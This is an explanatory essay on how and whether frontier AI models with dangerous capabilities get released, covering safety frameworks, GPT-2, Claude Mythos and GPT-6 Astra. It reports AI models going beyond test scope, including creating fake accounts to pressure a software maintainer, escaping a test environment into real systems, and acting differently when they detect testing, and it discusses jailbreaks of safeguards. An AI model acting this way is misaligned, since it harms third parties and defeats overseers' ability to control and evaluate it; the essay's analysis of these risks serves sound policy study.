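# Releasing AI Models with Dangerous Capabilities: The Ethics and Who Should Decide

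## What does releasing a model mean, and what makes one dangerous?

A developer releases an AI model when it gives people outside the company access to it, whether to a few vetted partners or to anyone who wants to download a copy. Deciding whether to release a model is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build such models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. Some frontier models have dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misuses them or if the model uses them unprompted. One example is the ability to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write the code to exploit it.

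Developers can rarely separate a model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, points out that systems that write working software also help create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Developers therefore have to decide who gets the model and under what controls.

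### Misuse, and models that exceed their instructions

Misuse, the simpler case, is when a person uses a model's skill to do deliberate harm. For example, a criminal with little technical training might ask a model for a way into a hospital's network and get a working attack. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

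A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, was testing how well several models could hack. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

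Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the UK AISI counted 19 such actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, those totals do not show which is more prone to such actions. They also do not give a rate for ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately switched internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and it conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

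The two kinds of harm call for different precautions. Checking customers' identities helps a lot against criminals but does very little to stop a model from going too far on behalf of an honest customer. Withholding a model from release doesn't fully remove the danger either, because its developers and their contractors still run it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during tests. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models may have mistaken real targets for simulated ones, which makes these cases less clear-cut than the fake accounts.

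### Forms of release

Developers can release a model at several levels of openness, though people often talk as if models were only "open" or "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 and sorts the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A more open release makes a model easier for outsiders to study and audit, but makes its use harder to control.

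Much depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. The table simplifies Solaiman's scale to four positions.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | In principle, all use | Yes |
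| Restricted release | People or organisations the developer has vetted | Use on its own servers; little if partners hold the weights | Yes, as long as it keeps the weights |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone with an account, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Requests and answers, account by account | Yes, by changing or withdrawing the service |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing once a copy leaves its servers | No |

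Internal deployment is the closed end of the scale, though strictly speaking it is not a release. Solaiman notes that, at the extreme, only a select group inside the company knows that the model exists. Outsiders then cannot examine it.

Restricted release, also known as trusted access, has become more common. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of an article in TIME, gives GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples. Solaiman treats vetting users as a choice separate from the level of release, so a developer can combine it with access on its own servers or with downloads. The combination matters because a developer can cut off a partner who connects to its servers, but a partner who has the weights can send them to others. Even on the developer's servers, vetted users can share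 passwords or screens.

Plans for gradual release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

With public access, the developer can track accounts, limit how many requests each one makes and shut the service down. Shutting it down prevents further use, but a user who has already obtained working attack code still has it.

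*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open weights come with "no undo button". Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also strip out a model's safeguards by cheaply retraining it on new data, which is called fine-tuning. The paper adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. Many people call these models "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code that the term traditionally covers.

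### Safeguards, thresholds and system cards

Safeguards are measures to prevent people from using a model to cause harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, monitor conversations for abuse, and close the accounts of people who persist. Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine them.

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. People generally disguise a forbidden request or break it into steps that look harmless one by one. Bengio and colleagues find that such attacks have become more difficult but still succeed at a high rate. A developer can keep patching holes after release if the model runs on its own servers, but it has to get an open-weight model's safeguards right beforehand.

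Stronger safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so developers don't apply the strongest ones to everything. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and access before release, or stop. This approach depends on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

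Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is often the most detailed public account of a model, but the company that writes it also wants to sell the model.

### GPT-2: the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced a model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. The model was small by present standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in a fairly convincing style, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

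*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warns that GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, automate abuse on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords). OpenAI released only a small version of the model to allow time for discussion, though it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

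OpenAI then released the versions in order of size: 117 million parameters in February, 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI later gave the size of the May version as 355 million.) From May, it gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the larger versions, which made GPT-2 a restricted release as well as a staged one. In explaining the May release, OpenAI argued that many others could already train a system of similar ability. This is an early form of the argument from marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what would exist without it.

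When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, after nine months, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had, however, fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a survey by Cornell, another partner, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of ten for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version, and this small gap made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, a rate the company judged too low to rely on alone.

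The finding on misuse is weaker than it looks. OpenAI reported it on the day it released the largest version, so the finding covers only the period when the public had the smaller ones. It is about equally consistent with the view that caution worked and the view that there had been little to fear.

Many researchers had held the second view from the start. VentureBeat reported at the time that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had given journalists the full model before publishing its research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with few resources and would do little to stop malicious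 groups from copying it. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad.

Anandkumar was right that others could copy it. Several researchers reproduced the work in whole or in part within the year, according to a CSET retrospective. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. People who worked on AI policy responded much more warmly, according to the same retrospective. They were glad that someone had started a discussion of publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

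Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case for publishing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, because people who have heard of Photoshop don't trust every photograph. He considered GPT-2 deceptive, so he thought openness was the better protection, perhaps after a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, countered that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

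Zhang's argument was reasonable for a text generator in 2019, but it applies poorly to models that can break into computers, because knowing about an attack does not repair the server.

### What models can do in late 2026

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

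GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The report also lists reasons for caution: the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, success in every run is unlikely to be luck. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

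OpenAI's safeguards limit the public's access to that level of skill. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and open-weight models are improving too. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest simulation.

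The evidence on biology is less direct, because nobody can safely run the equivalent test from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, find that general-purpose models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This falls well short of showing that a novice with a model could succeed. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and some laboratory skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how much those obstacles hold people back.

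## How do companies decide whether a model may be released?

Most large developers follow roughly the same steps before a release. Staff test what the model can do and compare the results with the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework. They also test the safeguards, write a report on the remaining risk and ask colleagues to criticise the report. One or two executives then decide whether to release the model, the board hears about the decision, and the company publishes some account of its reasoning.

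Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out these steps in detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers similar ground. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document that matches its practices to new rules in California and the European Union, but described the older framework as still the foundation. Both companies wrote their own frameworks and can change them.

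### From the first tests to publication

A company tests a version of the model for a list of harms it is worried about. The tests produce scores, transcripts and expert opinions. To check whether the model could help someone make weapons, testers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of these tasks from OpenAI's latest tests. In one, the model read about unpublished experiments by seven academics and estimated how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In another, it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

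Such tests can miss a danger because the list of harms is incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Testers may also fail to get the model to perform at its best. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that some of its tests in 2024 left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model.

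The model that testers examine may also differ from the one that customers get. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for its ability to automate AI research. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR took no payment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the system card, though METR approved the final wording.

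Next, the company decides whether the results put the model over a threshold. Anthropic has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and AI that can do the work of whole research teams. None of the four covers hacking, though Anthropic tests for it and reports the results in its system cards. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It distinguishes two levels of capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

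Both companies define their thresholds mainly in words, so someone has to decide which test scores meet them. This has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A company can also redefine a threshold as its models get close to it. Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026 and its definition for automated research in July. It logged both changes publicly and said the new definitions better described the dangers it had in mind. They may well do so, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is more accurate or just more convenient for the company.

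If the model has crossed a threshold, or might have, the company needs to know whether its safeguards will hold. Staff and outsiders try to jailbreak the model, and Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays people who report jailbreaks. The company can then estimate how hard it would be to get around the safeguards reliably. That estimate can go out of date as soon as someone finds a new method, and Anthropic writes that it cannot give guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. One of its goals is for its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty hunters combined, so outsiders presumably still find some that the staff miss.

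All of this goes into a written assessment. At Anthropic, staff specialists write it, and the company calls it a Risk Report. It has to describe the feared harms, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists ways its own argument could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. One section is Claude's own review of the assessment.

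However, Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. A new model gets a system card, plus a separate risk analysis if Anthropic considers it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. The policy prescribes a full round of criticism, approval and notice to the board only for Risk Reports. For a model released between reports, it requires the approval of an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

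The internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic collects comments from staff and usually from some trusted outsiders. OpenAI has a standing internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. Reviewers at both companies advise the people who decide, so their influence depends on how seriously executives take them.

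At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and at OpenAI, management does. A chief executive also has to keep the company in business, and neither company's framework contains a number that would determine the decision automatically. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to an automatic rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

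After the two Anthropic executives approve a Risk Report, they must promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. They must attach the internal criticism, which makes it harder to hide a dispute. But the directors normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument from marginal risk.

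Finally, Anthropic publishes the report with some passages removed. It must acknowledge each cut and aims to give a brief reason, and it must give the complete text to at least 200 employees. It has to commission a full outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the cuts are also so large that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. The trust can also request a review. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

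### Who does what at each company

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) follows a similar sequence but is less specific about the people involved. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is low enough.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk report? | Specialists on the staff | Staff, who report separately on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, as a safety case |
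| Who reviews it? | Other employees, usually some outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The same governance body, which must find the safety case adequate |
| Who must be told? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's safety committee can see the process and review decisions | Governments, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety |
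| What risk is acceptable? | No fixed limit; the company must explain why the benefits justify the risk | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The safety case must show that risk is down to an acceptable level |

Only OpenAI gives figures for the harm it has in mind, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not say how likely such harm may be before a release becomes unacceptable, a figure that an engineer designing a dam or an aircraft would normally need as well.

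The other large American developers described their procedures more briefly in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who had to be satisfied that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical". xAI came closest to a numerical test, saying it would release a model that answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous questions on its list. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how much damage the remaining answers could do.

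### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it had to check the model against both of its weapons thresholds. The lower threshold covers helping people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make a known weapon. Anthropic already treated earlier Mythos models as having reached it. The dispute is about the higher threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2.

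A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts without whom most groups currently cannot develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top universities. Without advanced AI, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The model crosses the threshold if it could fill that role from the weapon's design to its use, and the result could be at least as deadly as COVID-19.

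Anthropic had found this judgement difficult for months. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

For Mythos 5.2, teams worked with the model on two harmless problems that resemble parts of the real task. One involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants on one problem, and 14 of the 16 on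 the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Those results suggest that the model saves a lot of time. The quality of the plans was much less impressive. No report for this model or any earlier one has scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The best report overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts, who presumably needed the model least. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at searching the literature and at computational analysis but poor at identifying which technical details mattered.

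This supports Anthropic's conclusion fairly well. A leading specialist is valuable mostly for knowing which plans will work, and the model was weakest at judging that. The time savings are weaker evidence because they rest on graders' estimates and participants' own impressions. The teams also reported serious problems with the software around the model, so better tools could raise the scores without any change to the model.

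Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but he objected to the method. He objected that each new model scores somewhat higher than the last and Anthropic then decides whether the threshold has been crossed, while nobody outside the company knows what score would cross it. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' typical failures, suddenly increasing what people can do with them. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

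He has a good point, particularly if the jump comes from users rather than from a new model. A test before release measures what a few dozen people can do with the model in a short time. After release, far more people have months to find better ways of using it, and they can share what they learn. It would help to repeat the test on models already public and to state beforehand what result would cross the threshold.

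However, it is expensive to run such exercises often. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on the previous model, points out that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 it found dated from May, two Mythos releases earlier.

If the model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to extend its existing biology protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share proposals for detecting them with policymakers, but not to withhold the model. Anthropic released the model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos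 5.2, which has fewer of these safeguards. Anthropic therefore had to decide how far the safeguards should reach and who should get Mythos 5.2.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was wrong about another threshold in the same system card. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. The company points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July it also clarified in its policy that steady or slowing overall progress does not count as such an acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI. METR's figure,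 even if correct, is therefore not enough to show that Anthropic broke its own rule.

### Do the tests predict real harm?

Written tests of biological knowledge are cheap to run, and models do well on them, but a high score does not necessarily mean that a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026).

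The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks.

Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI and 6.6 percent of the group without it did, which is four or five people in each. Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but this could also have been chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat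 less likely to more than twice as likely.

So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It also suggests that written tests overstate the danger from beginners, since lab work depends heavily on manual skill and noticing mistakes. But it is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed one. A developer whose model has millions of users might worry even about an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect.

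The result also doesn't carry over to the judgement on Mythos 5.2, because the participants were beginners, whereas CB-2 concerns well-funded teams with scientific training, and the models were more than a year older. Any study like this one is also slow compared with the pace of releases. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A company that waited for a trial of this kind before every release would release far fewer models. Developers instead use quicker tests and judge what the results imply.

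### How complete are the frameworks?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies handle risk, graded the published policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on each criterion. They published a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular score.

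Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies for each criterion would score 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
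| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which probably depends less on new science than any other area. Other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing such a post in detail, and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar one. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

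Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues object to terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" when they have no measurable definition, and to phrases such as "may consider" in passages about pausing development. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, but a commitment only to consider a pause is difficult to violate.

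The low scores reflect what companies had written down, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. The researchers gave credit for commitments without judging their quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so companies with a different idea of good risk management might reasonably object to them.

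The grades also predate the current versions of some frameworks, including Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which could raise or lower the company's score. Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and later gave its trust a say in choosing outside reviewers, which should help its governance score. But it also replaced some firm safeguard commitments with recommendations that it follows only in part, and Stelling and colleagues had already marked companies down for weakening earlier promises without a clear justification.

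## What have companies done when a model looked too dangerous?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models because of their capabilities or their behaviour in tests. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and released a public model of the same class in June. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, released it in September and abandoned its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same month. In late November, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed releases and training. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which had reasons to appear careful in addition to their reasons for caution.

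### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It was a general-purpose model, like Claude Opus 4.6 before it, but the company was worried about its skill at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to attack systems.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's main findings about Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also compared it with Opus 4.6 on a set of Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the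 experiment. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit.

Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, so that experiment measured only how well the models write exploits. And 181 is a count, not a success rate. But the gap between two and 181 is so large that neither point changes the conclusion much.

Some of the exploits were elaborate. A browser runs a web page's code inside a sealed compartment, called a sandbox, so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview combined four flaws to get out of both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also wrote an attack on FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, that gave someone without an account complete control of the machine. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said the model could chain together as many as five flaws that were of little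 use individually. Software teams often put off fixing minor flaws, so an attacker with this skill can use many more of them.

Anthropic gave the model to a group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and they were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic pledged $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. (The credits pay for Anthropic's own service, so they presumably cost the company less than $100 million in cash would.)

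The company argued mainly that defenders should have a head start, because it expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach the same level before long. The head start only helps if the partners fix the flaws they find before attackers get a comparable model.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. Critics of OpenAI had said much the same about GPT-2. But Willison thought the caution was justified this time. He also checked Carlini's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison found the published fix, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

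One confirmed flaw does not prove that there are thousands, but other evidence also suggested that Mythos Preview was capable of serious hacking. In April, it completed a simulated network attack for the AI Security Institute. Maintainers of widely used software had also noticed a change in AI-written security reports before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the core of the Linux operating system, said the reports had gone from obviously wrong to good within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on them.

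The maintainers' experience supports Anthropic's alarm, but it also suggests that the restriction could have only a limited effect. Many of those reports presumably came from people using models that were already public. Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Holding back Mythos Preview kept attackers from using the best model for writing exploits, but they still had other good tools, which were improving.

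Anthropic seems to have made this decision by judgement rather than under a rule, because its safety framework, at least in the version in force since July, has no capability threshold for hacking. The company said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before the public could use models of this class, and that it planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model.

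### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic decided nine weeks later that it had good enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. The two products run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

When a user asks Fable 5 for something risky, a filter is supposed to detect the request and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete it. The filter covers certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. It also covers distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), so this part of the system protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

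If a company passes a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, a user with an innocent question still gets an answer, so the company can use a stricter filter. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8. She expected this to happen less often as testing continued.

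Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic offered it to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including the Glasswing partners, and said it was working with the US government on the deployment. The company was also designing a standard way for others to apply, but Penn gave no clear date for it.

Axios pointed out how quickly Anthropic's position had changed. In April, the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class, and less than three months later it was selling one to the public at twice the price of its Opus models. The safeguards had improved in the meantime, but the model had not become less dangerous. In recent tests, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw.

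Penn defended the release by saying that Anthropic had run internal safety evaluations and had both its own staff and outsiders attack the safeguards. Those are the right kinds of test, and the release followed the plan Anthropic had announced in April. But Anthropic both set the condition for release and judged whether it had met it. It is also impossible to tell from a list of tests how often the filter fails, which matters for Fable 5 because a jailbreak that reliably gets past the filter would give any customer roughly what Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

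### GPT-6 Astra

In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the incident changed how the AI companies thought about making their models more powerful. GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI had delayed it by 10 August.

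OpenAI explained the delay on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. The company was also concerned about misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were misaligned to varying degrees. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and introduced new safety practices.

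It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, arguing that the dangers had been theoretical then but had since become real. That is a fair reason to revise the framework, but a company that rewrites its highest threshold just as a model may be crossing it makes its decision harder to check. Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds in May and July raise the same problem.

Anthropic, by contrast, had said four days before OpenAI's explanation that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign and that companies should take as long as they need to reach a reasonable standard of safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort. He thought that more of OpenAI's researchers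 would have left without it, and that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

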